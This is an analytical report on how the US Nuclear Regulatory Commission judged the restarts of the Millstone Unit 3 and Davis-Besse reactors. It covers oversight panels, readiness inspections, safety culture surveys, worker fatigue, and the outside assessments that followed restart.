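The rule is reasonable in principle, because a reactor has so many parts and documents that some mismatches will always remain, and shutting it down for every one would add little to safety. But the rule depends on the licensee's engineers judging operability honestly. The dispute over Unit 1's containment had shown that the official answer could be wrong, so the staff's plan to review each judgement at Unit 3 was an important safeguard.

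Ordinary maintenance could also wait. The licensee aimed to have fewer than 500 open jobs that workers could do while the reactor was running. About 550 other jobs awaited a future outage, and the licensee reviewed them and concluded that none was needed for startup. Callan explained that this second backlog was growing because employees were now reporting smaller problems, so its size was not in itself a bad sign.

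### Davis-Besse: who was on the panel?

The NRC announced on 29 April 2002 that it would oversee Davis-Besse under Chapter 0350. The oversight panel's charter listed eight members, all NRC employees. John Grobe was chairman and William Dean vice chairman. The others were two regional branch chiefs, a section chief and a project manager from the headquarters reactor office, the senior resident inspector at Davis-Besse, and a senior risk analyst.

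Five of the eight panel members, including Grobe, worked for Region III, the NRC office responsible for inspecting the plant. They knew the plant well, but the panel was judging the recovery from a failure to which the NRC had contributed, because its inspectors had not recognized the warning signs. Observers from the state of Ohio joined the later readiness inspections but had no vote on the panel.

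The panel's checklist had seven headings, which Myers (2003), in *Submittal of Revision 6 of the Nuclear Operating Business Practice*, used to organize the licensee's own review:

1. causes of the failure
2. equipment important to safety
3. programs important to safety, including corrective action
4. organizational effectiveness and human performance
5. readiness for restart
6. licensing issues
7. the commitments in the confirmatory action letter

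The fourth heading covered the organizational failings behind the corrosion, and the panel's assessment of safety culture belonged there.

The procedure of Lew Myers, chief operating officer of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, required the company to satisfy itself that the plant was ready before it restarted the reactor. The manager of each control-room shift had to ask the crew about unresolved safety concerns, make sure that someone addressed them, and sign a statement that the crew and plant were ready. The plant manager and five directors then recommended restart, and Myers gave the company's final approval. A company board could exempt an unfinished item in writing. The signatures made particular people responsible for the claim that the plant was ready, but later inspections showed that such a claim could be premature.

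### How the panel closed an item

The Restart Action Matrix was a much longer list of the individual issues behind the seven headings. For each issue, the staff completed a form that described the issue, its resolution and the supporting evidence. *Minutes of Internal Meeting of the Davis-Besse Oversight Panel* (Grobe, 2004) includes the forms that the panel approved on 18 February, shortly before restart.

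The reactor's new lid was fairly simple to verify. FirstEnergy had replaced the corroded lid with one from a site in Midland, Michigan. NRC inspectors reviewed the new lid's manufacturing records and the examinations of its metal, and later reviewed a leak test. They also observed a test of how quickly the control rods moved into the core.

Other items required more judgement. For example, the cables in some long electrical circuits had enough resistance that a short circuit might not draw enough current to blow the fuse, and the current could then flow indefinitely. FirstEnergy had planned to replace the fuses in March 2004. Inspectors considered this date reasonable because the risk was very low, and the panel closed the item without waiting for the work. The restart came that same month, so requiring the new fuses first might not have delayed it long.

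The panel also accepted a doubtful test of a valve in the service water system. The test procedure called for a flow of 10,000 gallons a minute, and FirstEnergy's accident analysis assumed about 10,300, but the test reached only 9,718. The company relied on an undocumented calculation that the valve would be fully open at any flow above 7,270. The NRC cited the company for failing to show directly that the valve had opened fully. But inspectors concluded from the flow and pressure that it probably had, so the panel did not make resolving the violation a condition of restart.

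The hardest items to verify concerned people. One item covered how managers, supervisors and quality inspectors would catch workers' mistakes. The panel closed it because FirstEnergy had started a program in which managers observed work and recorded what they saw. The company was also developing better monthly indicators of human performance, but the final version was not ready for NRC inspectors to review. The panel could therefore confirm that the program existed, but had less evidence on how well it worked.

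### The inspection of corrective action

Between March 2003 and January 2004, a team of six NRC inspectors and five NRC consultants examined whether FirstEnergy could find and fix its own problems. They spent five weeks at the plant, did the rest of the work in their offices, and reviewed how the company had handled several hundred defects.

The NRC team reported 29 violations, all of low significance. Two patterns worried the team more than any individual violation. FirstEnergy's staff did not examine the causes and extent of problems thoroughly enough, particularly in the design of safety systems, and its engineers produced poor calculations and analyses. The NRC (2004) also criticized the company for suspending its search for trends early in the shutdown and being slow to resume it. FirstEnergy's internal auditors had identified many of the same problems as the NRC team, but managers had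 not corrected them promptly or effectively. The NRC had made much the same criticism of Millstone.

The panel still closed the item, concluding that the program was "sufficiently acceptable for plant restart". The team thought that FirstEnergy's further planned improvements would work if the company carried them out properly, but most were too recent to test. The company was supposed to review its most important corrections six months after making them, but too few corrections had been in place long enough for the team to evaluate these reviews.

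One of the team's senior inspectors "did not concur" with the report, according to its sign-off sheet, which gives no reason. The inspector may have disagreed with a single technical point or with the decision to close the item, so the entry does not show that the inspector opposed restart. The NRC would have made its decision easier to assess by publishing the inspector's reasons with the report.

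### Why the NRC refused in December 2003

On 23 November 2003, FirstEnergy submitted its report supporting a restart of Davis-Besse. From 8 to 19 December, seven NRC inspectors tested whether the plant's people and equipment were ready. Four of them normally worked at other nuclear plants, so most of the team did not work with Davis-Besse's staff every day.

Operators had already made a series of mistakes in September, when FirstEnergy brought the plant up to normal operating pressure and temperature for a test. The company studied the mistakes and wrote a plan to correct them. The NRC (2004) reported that the corrections had not worked, because operators still gave incomplete briefings and did not consistently meet the company's standards.

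One incident involved the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure by keeping a bubble of steam above the water. When operators tried to form the bubble, some of the heaters did not switch on. The crew had not known that these heaters were unavailable. In another incident, a shift manager gave incorrect information at his morning meeting about two significant systems and the plant's overall level of risk, and the company relieved him of his watch.

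The team also looked at FirstEnergy's own readiness assessment, which contained 20 recommendations. The company had not properly entered several of them in its corrective action program.

The inspectors recorded four findings and graded all of them green, the lowest level of significance. None of the mistakes had disabled a safety system, and the grades alone would have given the panel little reason to delay the restart. But the team considered the mistakes together and concluded that there was no reasonable assurance that the operating staff were ready to run the plant at power. This was sensible, because a crew that doesn't know the state of its equipment during a shutdown may make a more dangerous mistake when the reactor is running.

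### What had changed by March 2004

Resident inspectors watched the control room more closely in late December and early January, and five of the seven inspectors returned in February. By then the plant was in hot standby, with higher temperature and pressure than in December, so operators faced more realistic conditions. The NRC (2004) found that briefings had improved, operators communicated clearly, and they generally knew the condition of their equipment. The inspectors now concluded that there was reasonable assurance that the staff could restart and operate Davis-Besse safely.

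The improvement was incomplete. The team recorded two more green findings, both about the auxiliary feedwater system, which provides backup cooling. Operators had misunderstood which rule applied, so they brought the plant into hot standby before testing the system's pumps after a repair. During a later test, they counted one train as available when an open drain valve had made it unavailable, a mistake similar to the one with the pressurizer heaters.

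Using the same inspectors made the two visits easier to compare. But seven weeks is long enough for people to improve their briefings, especially when they know that inspectors will return, and too short to show that they have formed lasting habits. The NRC also had no numerical threshold for "reasonable assurance" and relied on its judgement that operators now made fewer mistakes and managers corrected them faster.

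On 12 February 2004, the day the follow-up inspection ended, FirstEnergy asked for permission to restart. Six days later the panel closed the item on operations readiness and discussed a draft of its restart memorandum. FirstEnergy still had about 26 items to finish before it could move the plant into the next operating mode, and inspectors were reviewing 17 judgements about whether equipment was operable. The panel was also preparing an order for independent assessments after restart. The NRC approved the restart in March.

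### Two ways of dividing the work

| | Millstone Unit 3 | Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the NRC's conditions | Two orders, plus the watch list | Confirmatory action letter |
| Main outside check on engineering | Sargent & Lundy, hired by the licensee | NRC inspectors, with consultants on their team |
| Final readiness inspection | 14 inspectors in April 1998 | Seven inspectors in December 2003 and five in February 2004 |
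| Who decided | The Commission, with the last step left to its executive director | NRC regional management, on the panel's recommendation |
| Shutdown | March 1996 to summer 1998 | February 2002 to March 2004 |

The Millstone check used far more engineering labor than the inspections at Davis-Besse. Sargent & Lundy spent about 160,000 hours on Millstone Unit 3. The 11 members of the corrective-action team at Davis-Besse would have spent about 2,200 hours at the plant if they had all worked 40-hour weeks while there. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the team also worked off site and the NRC carried out other inspections at Davis-Besse. But an NRC panel would have needed many more staff to match the scale of the Millstone check.

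The consultants at Davis-Besse were more independent in one respect, because they worked for the NRC and not for the company they were checking. But the NRC was examining a plant whose problems it had itself overlooked. At Millstone, Sargent & Lundy was outside the NRC, but its client was the licensee. Using outside engineers who reported to the NRC and did not depend on the licensee for payment would have reduced both conflicts of interest.

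The Commission's vote made the decision to restart Millstone more public and politically accountable. It is less clear whether the vote improved the technical judgement, because the commissioners relied largely on the same staff who recommended restart. At Davis-Besse, the readiness inspectors and the panel were able to delay restart without a vote.

### The pressure of lost revenue

Millstone Unit 3 was shut for about 27 months, and Unit 2 for more than three years, until 1999. Davis-Besse was shut for about 25 months. The cost of the Millstone shutdowns brought Northeast Utilities close to bankruptcy.

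A rough calculation shows why. A 900-megawatt reactor, about the size of Davis-Besse, produces about 19,400 megawatt-hours a day at 90% of capacity. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a shutdown would cost its owner almost $780,000 a day in lost sales, or nearly $600 million over 25 months. Repairs would add to this, and fuel savings would reduce it slightly. On the same assumptions, the eight weeks between the ends of the December and February inspections would have cost about $43 million.

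The Inspector General charged that such costs had swayed NRC staff in 2001, when they decided to let Davis-Besse keep running. The NRC's chairman rejected the charge. It did not concern the later decision to restart the plant, but the owner had the same financial interest in both decisions.

The evidence from the restarts is mixed. At Millstone, the 14 inspectors reported that they had not seen managers make less cautious decisions to meet the schedule. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's refusal in December is good evidence that it would accept a costly delay when operators were not ready. But it also accepted the fuses and largely untested improvements to corrective action, which shows that it was willing to let some problems wait. It could have done so because the defects posed little risk, because of pressure to finish, or both.

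Chapter 0350 does not include the owner's losses among its criteria for restart. But because a long shutdown can affect safety elsewhere, the current edition says that the NRC's project manager should watch for signs that the licensee is paying for the recovery with money meant for its other reactors, and that inspectors at those sites should watch for equipment becoming less reliable.

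## How was safety culture assessed at Davis-Besse?

FirstEnergy had concluded that its own management was partly to blame for the corrosion in the reactor's lid, so the NRC's oversight panel wanted evidence that management had improved. Item 4.b of the panel's restart checklist covered whether the company's corrective actions on organizational effectiveness and human performance had worked. But no NRC rule set a passing level of safety culture. NRC inspectors had official guidelines for employee concerns programs and, to a limited extent, for the safety-conscious work environment. For everything else they relied on Commission policy statements, international documents and their own experience.

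The NRC did have a rule on corrective action, Criterion XVI of its quality assurance requirements, which obliges a licensee to correct defects and, for serious ones, to find the cause and prevent a repetition. If poor management had helped cause the corrosion, FirstEnergy had to correct the management. This gave the NRC a legal reason to examine safety culture without defining a pass mark, but it limited inspectors to judging whether the company had done enough to prevent a similar failure, which is a lower standard than having a good safety culture.

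NRC inspectors worked in three phases. They first checked whether FirstEnergy understood the causes, then whether it had chosen suitable remedies and carried them out, and finally whether the remedies were working. In the last phase they used three kinds of evidence: the company's ratings of itself, an outside evaluation, and their own interviews and observations.

### The licensee's own ratings

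FirstEnergy rated its safety culture in March, July and November 2003, as it prepared to move the plant through successive operating modes. Each time, managers and supervisors from all 21 organizations at the site met for two to four days. They rated attributes green, white, yellow or red, using information such as the share of staff willing to raise concerns, the number of overdue corrective actions and the pass rate of new operators. They then combined up to 17 attributes into a rating for each criterion, and five to seven criteria into a rating for each of three areas: policy, plant management and individuals.

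At first FirstEnergy had no clear way to combine the ratings. When NRC inspectors asked about this, the company devised a numerical system based on simple averages, which could have hidden a serious weakness. For example, if green counted as 4 and red as 1, a criterion with 16 green attributes and one red would average a nearly perfect 3.8, even if the red attribute mattered most for safety. The inspectors warned that such averages could lead to an inappropriate recommendation to restart, and FirstEnergy replaced them with a discussion of each attribute, criterion and area.

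The inspectors also thought that yellow was too easy to earn in several cases. FirstEnergy defined yellow as acceptable for restart but needing prompt attention, so a lenient definition could let a poor result pass. The company rewrote many of the definitions, and the inspectors reviewed the others case by case without finding a reason to stop the restart. They saw ten revisions of the procedure, which improved it but made ratings from different months harder to compare.

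The inspectors valued the meetings because managers were willing to challenge one another's conclusions. But the managers were judging an organization they ran, with little direct information from their staff. Supervisors were supposed to survey workers informally beforehand, yet only 26% of the workers the NRC asked had taken part in such a survey. The NRC accepted the ratings as useful only if the company supplemented them with staff surveys.

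### The outside evaluation

FirstEnergy had also promised an independent evaluation and hired Performance, Safety, and Health Associates to do it. Four consultants, led by the psychologist Sonja Haber, worked at the plant in February 2003, and two others oversaw the project and reviewed the report. They used a method that researchers had first developed with NRC support. Canada's nuclear regulator had applied a modified version to its own licensees.

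The method draws on a three-level model of culture by Edgar Schein, a scholar of organizational culture. The first level is the visible signs of a culture, such as written policies. The second is the values an organization claims to hold, such as "safety first". The third is the basic assumptions that its members may take for granted and never state. A consultant can read the policies but has to infer the assumptions from what people say and do, so the team used several methods and checked whether their results agreed.

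| Method | What the consultants did | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Studied how the organization worked and how information moved through it | About 30 documents or sets of documents |
| Structured interviews | Asked selected questions for about an hour | 88 people, out of 96 requested |
| Behavioral rating scales | Had each interviewee rate four kinds of organizational behavior | About 330 completed scales |
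| Behavioral checklists | Recorded what people did in meetings, shift handovers and other work | More than 50 observations |
| Written survey | Invited all permanent staff to answer questions about culture, communication and their work | 661 of 830 people, or 79.6% |

The rating scales tied each score to a description of behavior, so two people who gave the same score were more likely to mean the same thing. The scales covered 11 subjects, including communication, training and how the organization solved problems.

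The consultants looked for five characteristics of a good safety culture: the organization clearly values safety, holds people accountable for it, includes it in all activities, has leaders who promote it, and learns from experience. They concluded that these were "not yet clearly evident" at Davis-Besse. They gave no overall score and did not say whether the plant should restart.

The plant did well on open reporting. Most staff said raising problems had never been difficult, and they were submitting more condition reports, including some that criticized management. They complained that the company did not resolve the problems they raised, which fits the history of the corroded lid.

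The average survey score for attention to safety was high, but managers believed more strongly than their staff that the organization valued safety. The consultants had not typically found this gap at other nuclear plants where they had used the same survey.

In most of the meetings the consultants observed, senior managers did most of the talking, while junior staff rarely offered information or challenged an assumption, which may partly explain the gap. People exchanged more information when the senior managers were absent. Senior managers told the consultants that the plant's managers did not know how to make decisions. The senior managers were trying to change behavior through "rapid, continuous, unexpected" action, which the consultants thought would discourage people from taking responsibility. The consultants noticed that people discussed safety unusually frankly at one regular meeting,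 but the company cancelled that meeting halfway through their visit.

Staff also reported working 12 hours a day, six days a week, or 10 hours a day, seven days a week, for six months or more. The consultants warned that such hours could harm safety, and criticized managers for not telling staff when the long hours would end. This finding became important later in the year.

### How the NRC checked the evaluation

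The NRC's inspection team examined the methods that the company and its consultants had used to assess the plant's safety culture, and tested their findings. The NRC said that the inspection "was not an attempt" to assess the culture independently. The team included specialists in human behavior at work and two consultants with experience of Millstone's recovery. John Beck was the president of Little Harbor Associates, which had played a key role in that recovery, and Michael Brothers had been a vice president at Millstone.

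The inspectors found that the evaluation was not fully independent because FirstEnergy had chosen the people whom the consultants interviewed. A company could use that power to exclude critics. The inspectors concluded that it had not distorted the result, because the other methods agreed with the interviews and the survey was open to all permanent staff. They also compared the consultants' draft report of 20 March 2003 with the final version, a useful check on whether FirstEnergy had softened the conclusions, and found that the conclusions had hardly changed.

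Like Millstone's workers, staff who wanted the plant to reopen had a reason to give encouraging answers in both the survey and the interviews, so agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it may appear. The observations were a better check because they recorded behavior, although people may also act differently when a consultant is watching.

In 2003 the NRC team did its own interviews with 39 randomly chosen workers and 20 supervisors and managers. 95% of the workers said they had felt no pressure to give positive answers in safety culture surveys to get the plant restarted. But when the interviewers asked for details, 36% of those who replied described some pressure or said they had heard comments of that kind.

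Other questions produced similar contradictions. All the workers who answered said that their supervisors had received training on the safety-conscious work environment, but when the NRC asked for more detail, 91% of those who replied admitted that they did not know. The follow-up questions made the interviews more informative by showing that some of the high percentages from yes-or-no questions reflected politeness or guesswork, so a simple count of favorable answers could be misleading.

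The inspectors found more concrete weaknesses in how FirstEnergy handled complaints. Its new employee concerns program had received more than ten complaints that workers were being discouraged from writing condition reports. Investigators considered each one alone and upheld none, and nobody examined whether together they formed a pattern. That many complaints are a reason to look at the managers involved, even if each is hard to prove on its own.

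The company had also set up a committee to review proposed action against employees, much as Millstone had. The committee did not routinely review reassignments or the withdrawal of qualifications, and it did not cover action by contractors.

The NRC team still concluded that FirstEnergy's actions had improved the plant's safety culture overall. The team would probably have recommended closing item 4.b if the company had not then given it the detailed results of a new staff survey.

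### The November 2003 survey

FirstEnergy surveyed its staff about the safety-conscious work environment in March 2003 and again in November. Answers to some questions were more negative in November among staff in operations, plant engineering and quality assurance, and to a lesser extent in maintenance. Staff in these departments were less confident that managers put safety ahead of production and handled concerns properly, and that condition reports led to effective solutions. In some of these departments, fewer people were confident that they could challenge a risky decision or raise a concern without retaliation.

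These departments ran, maintained and checked the reactor. The inspectors advised the company to examine answers by department as well as for the whole site.

FirstEnergy was slow to treat the results as a problem. The manager of the employee concerns program held group discussions with about 40 people on 12 December, but the company did not write a condition report about the decline until the NRC pointed out its importance. It had also not entered the outside evaluation's findings into its corrective action program until the inspectors asked. This was a poor sign because the plant's earlier failure had been to leave known problems uncorrected.

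In the last week of December, a team of contractors interviewed every available member of the affected departments in groups. The team attributed the decline to long working hours, an unrealistic schedule, poor communication, remarks by managers, and the growing number of minor condition reports. Some of the contractors had worked for FirstEnergy on safety culture before, so the NRC did not consider them fully independent, though it saw no sign that this had affected their findings.

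### What the NRC asked the staff

The NRC tested the contractors' explanation in January and February 2004. Its team held 75 individual interviews and six group discussions with workers and first-line supervisors. It chose 70 of the interviewees at random and added five people who had asked to speak. Most came from the four departments with the clearest decline. The team also interviewed training department staff for comparison.

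The NRC team interviewed staff both individually and in groups to see whether people would be less frank in front of colleagues. The general results differed little. But the contractors, who had relied on group interviews, had missed the extent of workers' fatigue. Staff described it to the NRC and had already mentioned it in written comments on the survey.

| Subject | Answers in the individual interviews |
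|---|---|
| Whether working six or more 12-hour shifts a week had affected them | 81% said it had |
| Whether the hours had affected their ability to do their job | 49% yes, 51% no |
| Whether they had enough time to work safely | 44% yes, 13% no |
| Whether managers had given them mixed messages | 40% yes, 36% no |
| Whether a manager had made inappropriate comments to them | 17% yes, 35% no |
| Whether conflicts between schedule and safety would last | 49% called them temporary, 20% part of the culture |
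| Whether damage as serious as the corroded lid could happen again | 70% no, 10% yes |

Many of the figures do not add up to 100% because some people gave other answers or none. The even split on job performance understates the effect of the working hours, because people who said their work had not suffered also described being less efficient and asking colleagues to check their work for mistakes.

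Records of hours worked supported the complaints. In most departments, people averaged between 50 and 60 hours a week in 2003, and some averaged as many as 74. In operations, 52 people averaged more than 50% overtime, or over 60 hours a week if a normal week is 40. Some workers had begun to schedule important tasks early in the day, before they became too tired, and had not told their managers. A supervisor said the rate of minor errors had doubled late in the shutdown.

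The consultants had warned about these hours after their visit in February 2003, but FirstEnergy did not announce a reduction until 20 January 2004. Staff were also able to raise the subject, and did so through condition reports, public meetings and the employee concerns program, but managers did not respond adequately for almost a year.

The dispute over operating crews was less clear. FirstEnergy had rearranged the crews after the operators' mistakes in the September test, and some staff saw this as retaliation. Supervisors thought it might have been a reasonable way to match people's skills, but said managers had never explained it. A company recovering from poor performance has to be able to move people, so a fall in morale after such a change does not by itself prove the change was wrong.

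### Why the panel closed item 4.b

The NRC team recommended closing the item, and the panel did so on 5 February 2004. The team was satisfied that FirstEnergy had identified the main causes of the decline in the survey and had started to deal with them. The company had cut working hours, given managers more training, sent staff two plant updates a day and made its schedule more realistic. Workers generally said that they and their managers gave safety the highest priority. The team found no performance failure that it could attribute to the decline.

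The strongest point in favor of the decision is that staff openly criticized their managers in survey comments, to the company's contractors and to the NRC, rather than giving reassuring answers out of fear. Many of the complaints were also about the pressure of the restart effort, which might ease once the reactor was running.

But item 4.b concerned the effectiveness of corrective actions, and the panel had little chance to judge the latest ones. It closed the item 16 days after FirstEnergy announced shorter hours. The company had entered few of the planned corrections in its formal program and would not review their effect until the second quarter of the year, after the restart. The panel did not wait for another staff survey to show whether confidence had recovered.

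There is also reason for caution about the finding that performance had not suffered. In December, a separate NRC team had refused to accept that the operators were ready, and operations was one of the departments where survey answers had worsened. This does not show that poor morale caused the operators' mistakes, since fatigue or pressure to restart could have caused both, but it makes it harder to dismiss the survey answers as unrelated to safety.

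The panel could have closed the item on the condition that FirstEnergy repeat the survey within a few months and report the results by department. The NRC was already preparing to order outside assessments after the restart. These checks could detect a further decline, but they could not show that the plant had met the standard before it restarted.

### Does a survey describe the plant or predict its future?

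Performance, Safety, and Health Associates called its evaluation a "point in time" snapshot but added that cultural beliefs do not change quickly. A snapshot can help a regulator find current problems, such as exhausted operators. To decide on a restart, the regulator must also predict how people will behave when the reactor is running and the inspectors have left.

In February 2003 the consultants identified long hours, mixed messages from managers and an unreliable schedule, and all three appeared among the causes of the decline in November. Their evaluation was therefore a good guide to later dissatisfaction, but it did not test whether a low score predicts equipment faults or accidents.

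Other indicators can be misleading. The consultants noted that Davis-Besse had one of the best industrial safety records in the American nuclear industry. Staff pointed out that the figures excluded contractors, who often did the more dangerous jobs. Even if the figures were right, a low injury rate doesn't show that staff would notice acid corroding a reactor's lid.

Testing whether surveys predict performance would require results from many plants. A link between low scores and poor performance in the same year could mean that a weak culture causes faults, or that faults, repairs and extra inspections make staff unhappy. Researchers would have more reason to trust a survey if it predicted performance in later years, even after accounting for how well each plant was already doing. Davis-Besse was one plant, measured a few times during an unusual year, so it cannot settle the question.

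Surveys can still inform restart decisions despite this uncertainty. Inspectors can use a drop in one department's results to decide where to look, and the November survey served that purpose well. A pass mark, such as 80% favorable answers, is much harder to justify when nobody has shown what level of risk corresponds to it.

### Should a regulator judge culture at all?

In May 2004, two months after the restart, GAO auditors recommended that the NRC develop better ways to identify safety problems early and guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC disagreed with both recommendations, and GAO stood by them. The first recommendation is directly relevant to safety culture because people's attitudes and decisions may deteriorate long before a machine fails.

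In new instructions that August, set out in NRC's *Safety Culture Initiative Summary Results* (2005), the Commission told its staff to cover safety culture more fully in routine oversight, but not to survey licensees' employees. Staff were to rely on inspectors' observations and other available information, and to develop tools that would lead to more objective findings. The Commission also asked them to consider whether "safety management" would be a better name for part of the subject.

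There is a good argument for this caution. A manager's attitude is harder to assess than the flow through a valve, and two inspectors may disagree about it. If a licence depended on survey scores, managers would also have a strong reason to coach their staff. But a regulator that avoids surveys may miss warnings like the one at Davis-Besse, where the staff survey alerted the NRC to a decline that the company's managers had not treated as urgent.

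For the changes due in 2006, NRC staff and industry representatives agreed on a definition of safety culture and divided it into 14 components. In routine inspections, inspectors would consider nine components, including decision-making, work practices and willingness to raise concerns. They would examine the other five only in additional inspections of plants with problems. These five included accountability and the management of organizational change, both of which the outside consultants had found weak at Davis-Besse.

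The planned response depended on how badly a plant was performing:

- If inspectors made more than three findings in a year with a common cause in human performance or problem-solving, and the NRC was concerned about the licensee's progress, it would formally raise the issue.
- One finding could be enough if it concerned the safety-conscious work environment, provided that the effect was not isolated and the NRC was concerned about the licensee's response.
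- If the NRC raised the same issue in three consecutive assessment letters, it could ask the licensee to have its safety culture assessed.
- At a plant in the third column of the NRC's performance table, it could request an independent assessment if the licensee had failed to recognize that culture had contributed to its problems.
- At a plant in the fourth column, it would expect an independent assessment, and inspectors could also assess the culture themselves.

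This system gave inspectors a clearer reason to intervene than they had in 2002, and it limited the most intrusive checks to plants with poor records. But the staff wanted to detect a declining safety culture early, and most of the triggers required inspection findings first. The NRC team that investigated the November 2003 survey recorded no findings. A similar decline at a plant in routine operation might therefore have triggered none of these steps, even though the decline at Davis-Besse was serious enough to delay closing a restart item.

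In 2011 the Commission issued a policy statement on safety culture, which told licensees what it expected but still did not create a new legal requirement. Its 1996 statement on employees' freedom to raise concerns had taken the same approach.

The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 2017 that the NRC had shown it could make plant owners repair a poor safety culture, and should now repair its own. The group cited evidence that many NRC employees did not trust their managers. This is a reason to include outside specialists on the team and to publish the evidence behind their judgement, though it would not disqualify the agency from inspecting a licensee.

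## Did the improvements last after restart?

Little Harbor stayed at Millstone after Unit 3 restarted in the summer of 1998. The October 1996 order kept the firm there until the licensee had shown through its performance that it had corrected the original problems. In January 1999 NRC staff told the Commission that the licensee had done so. At Davis-Besse, the NRC issued its order for outside assessments on 8 March 2004, the day it approved the restart, so the oversight required by the order was only beginning.

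### How the Millstone order ended

NRC staff based their case in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's* (1999) on site visits about every three weeks and two week-long evaluations. In August 1998 the evaluation team listed eight issues to follow, including a reorganization of the whole site and what would replace Little Harbor. In October it found adequate progress overall, but it could not properly judge a plan to move some of the concerns program's cases to the human resources department because the licensee had hardly begun it.

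Complaints to the NRC had also fallen. Bill Dean, an NRC official, said the agency had received fewer than one allegation a month over the past six or seven months, compared with 40 to 50 a year historically, according to the transcript of NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight of Millstone Station's Employee Concerns* (1999). The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but workers could have had concerns and not reported them. John Markowicz, vice-chairman of Connecticut's advisory council, feared that workers who distrusted the licensee might now distrust the NRC too, because its Inspector General had just reported on how NRC staff handled harassment complaints at Millstone. That report was too recent to explain six months of few allegations. Workers were also writing about 10,000 condition reports a year, so they had not stopped reporting problems to the company.

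The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked what the staff had checked for themselves. They had talked to employees but had relied on Little Harbor's interviews instead of doing rigorous ones of their own. Jackson told them to inspect the work environment as rigorously as any technical area, and asked for a written list of the warning signs that would make them act.

John Beck, Little Harbor's president, supported closing the order. His firm had suggested that outside oversight should end when it no longer made a difference, and he thought that point had come. His colleague Billie Garde was more cautious, saying that the workforce had not fully regained its trust. She wanted the licensee to keep its large support organization through the reorganization and the first refuelling.

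The licensee planned to hire Little Harbor for periodic audits after the order ended. The firm's contract barred it from other work for Northeast Utilities for 12 months afterwards, much like the rule for Sargent & Lundy. The staff agreed to drop this rule because they considered the firm's work independent and critical, and because local people wanted it to stay. But the firm was recommending an end to its compulsory role while arranging for the licensee to hire it voluntarily. Beck answered that the public and the NRC would get each report when managers did. That would prevent managers from hiding a critical report, but the firm could still write a milder one.

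A group of employees also spoke in the licensee's favor. Robert Barron, a shift manager, said that three years earlier Unit 2 had nearly 1,000 uninvestigated condition reports, between 30 and 270 days old. He said the average age of reports awaiting investigation was now under 30 days. This was a concrete improvement, but the speakers were not a representative sample, because they were volunteers and Barron had just accepted a new management post.

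Markowicz wanted the order to keep Little Harbor on call until Unit 2 had restarted, the reorganization was complete and the NRC had answered the Inspector General. Residents had expressed similar worries at a public meeting in December about the firm leaving during so much upheaval.

On 9 March 1999 four of the five commissioners voted to close the order, according to NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999). Greta Dicus argued that the licensee should have the chance to demonstrate its commitment. Jeffrey Merrifield relied partly on the promised audits and wanted them to continue until the licensee had remedied the programs' acknowledged "fragility". Jackson dissented in part. She pointed out that the staff justified ending compulsory oversight partly by the audits that would follow, and she wanted an amended order or licence to make those audits binding. Her argument was better, because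 if the audits were a reason to close the order, they should have been compulsory, and the licensee had already offered to carry them out.

The commissioners also voted before the NRC had finished with the old retaliation cases. The staff did not expect to announce enforcement action over the 1997 motor-operated valve case until the Commission had decided on the order. NRC's *Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999), a review team's report on three disputed discrimination cases, is dated 12 March, three days after the vote. These cases were about past events, so they did not show that retaliation was continuing. But the commissioners did not have the agency's final findings on them when deciding whether the licensee had corrected its past problems.

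### What later audits found at Millstone

The Commission authorized Unit 2's restart in April 1999, and the reactor restarted in May. The licensee kept its promise about the audits. Between October 1999 and February 2000, Little Harbor spent almost four weeks at the site and spoke to more than 80 people, over half of whom had asked to talk to the firm. It also read about half of the concerns program's recently completed files, including every one that alleged retaliation.

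Beck and Garde presented the results at a public meeting recorded in the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council's *Verbatim Proceedings* (2000). They concluded that the licensee was maintaining a safety-conscious work environment. Only one person they spoke to was hesitant to raise a nuclear safety concern. But complaints about pay, schedules and the reorganization had increased, particularly in the maintenance department.

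The concerns program asked everyone who used it why they had not gone to a line manager. About 5.7% cited fear of retaliation in 1998, and about 2% in 1999. In the latest quarter nobody did, which Garde called a major step forward. If the program took about 50 cases that quarter, roughly its rate in 1997, and the true share was still 2%, there would be a 36% chance of finding none. If the share were still at its 1998 level, the chance would be about 5%. The figures are therefore evidence of improvement since 1998, but not of further improvement in that quarter. They also leave out anyone too frightened to use the program.

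Garde noticed that the incidents that still occurred often involved new supervisors, who had either missed the training on handling concerns or not absorbed it. The reorganization had replaced much of the supervisory staff. An organization can evidently lose part of what it has learned through ordinary staff turnover.

NRC inspectors reached much the same view in early 2000. The slides for NRC's *Millstone Station Employee Concerns and Safety Conscious Work Environment Inspection* describe the work environment as "generally healthy" and report that the licensee had maintained its performance since October 1999. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council planned to keep monitoring the subject in 2001, when it expected Dominion Resources to take over the station.

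Dominion bought Millstone that year. It settled an enforcement case with the NRC in 2015, but the longer record is reassuring. The Day reported that in 2020 NRC inspectors found eight violations in more than 8,000 hours of inspection and related work, and that both reactors stayed under the agency's normal level of oversight. That is about one violation per 1,000 hours. Before Unit 3's restart, inspectors checking its design had found 28 in about 12,000 hours, or 2.3 per 1,000. The inspections were of different kinds, so the two rates can't measure the improvement precisely, but they show no sign of a relapse.

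### Davis-Besse after March 2004

The March 2004 order required FirstEnergy to commission outside assessments of four subjects every year for five years: operations, engineering, corrective action and safety culture. The company had to send each report to the NRC within 45 days of the assessment's end, with action plans for any area that needed improvement. The first engineering assessment found such areas, according to FENOC's *Confirmatory Order Independent Assessment Engineering Programs Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (FENOC is FirstEnergy's nuclear operating company). NRC teams made their own visits as well. The results on safety culture changed considerably over three years:

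| Date | Assessor | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2004 | NRC team | Corrective actions generally effective, with setbacks in two departments |
| October 2004 | FirstEnergy's staff survey | Key departments more negative than in November 2003 |
| November 2004 | Outside team led by Sonja Haber | No significant change since February 2003 |
| September–October 2005 | NRC team | Improving, but two departments still negative |
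| October–November 2007 | SYNERGY, a consulting firm | "Highly Effective" |

In the summer of 2004 the NRC team held 11 group interviews and found that managers were communicating more but had no way to tell whether staff had understood them. Poor communication about two events had made some operations and maintenance staff less willing to report their own errors or challenge senior managers' decisions. The team still judged the work environment acceptable for continued operation.

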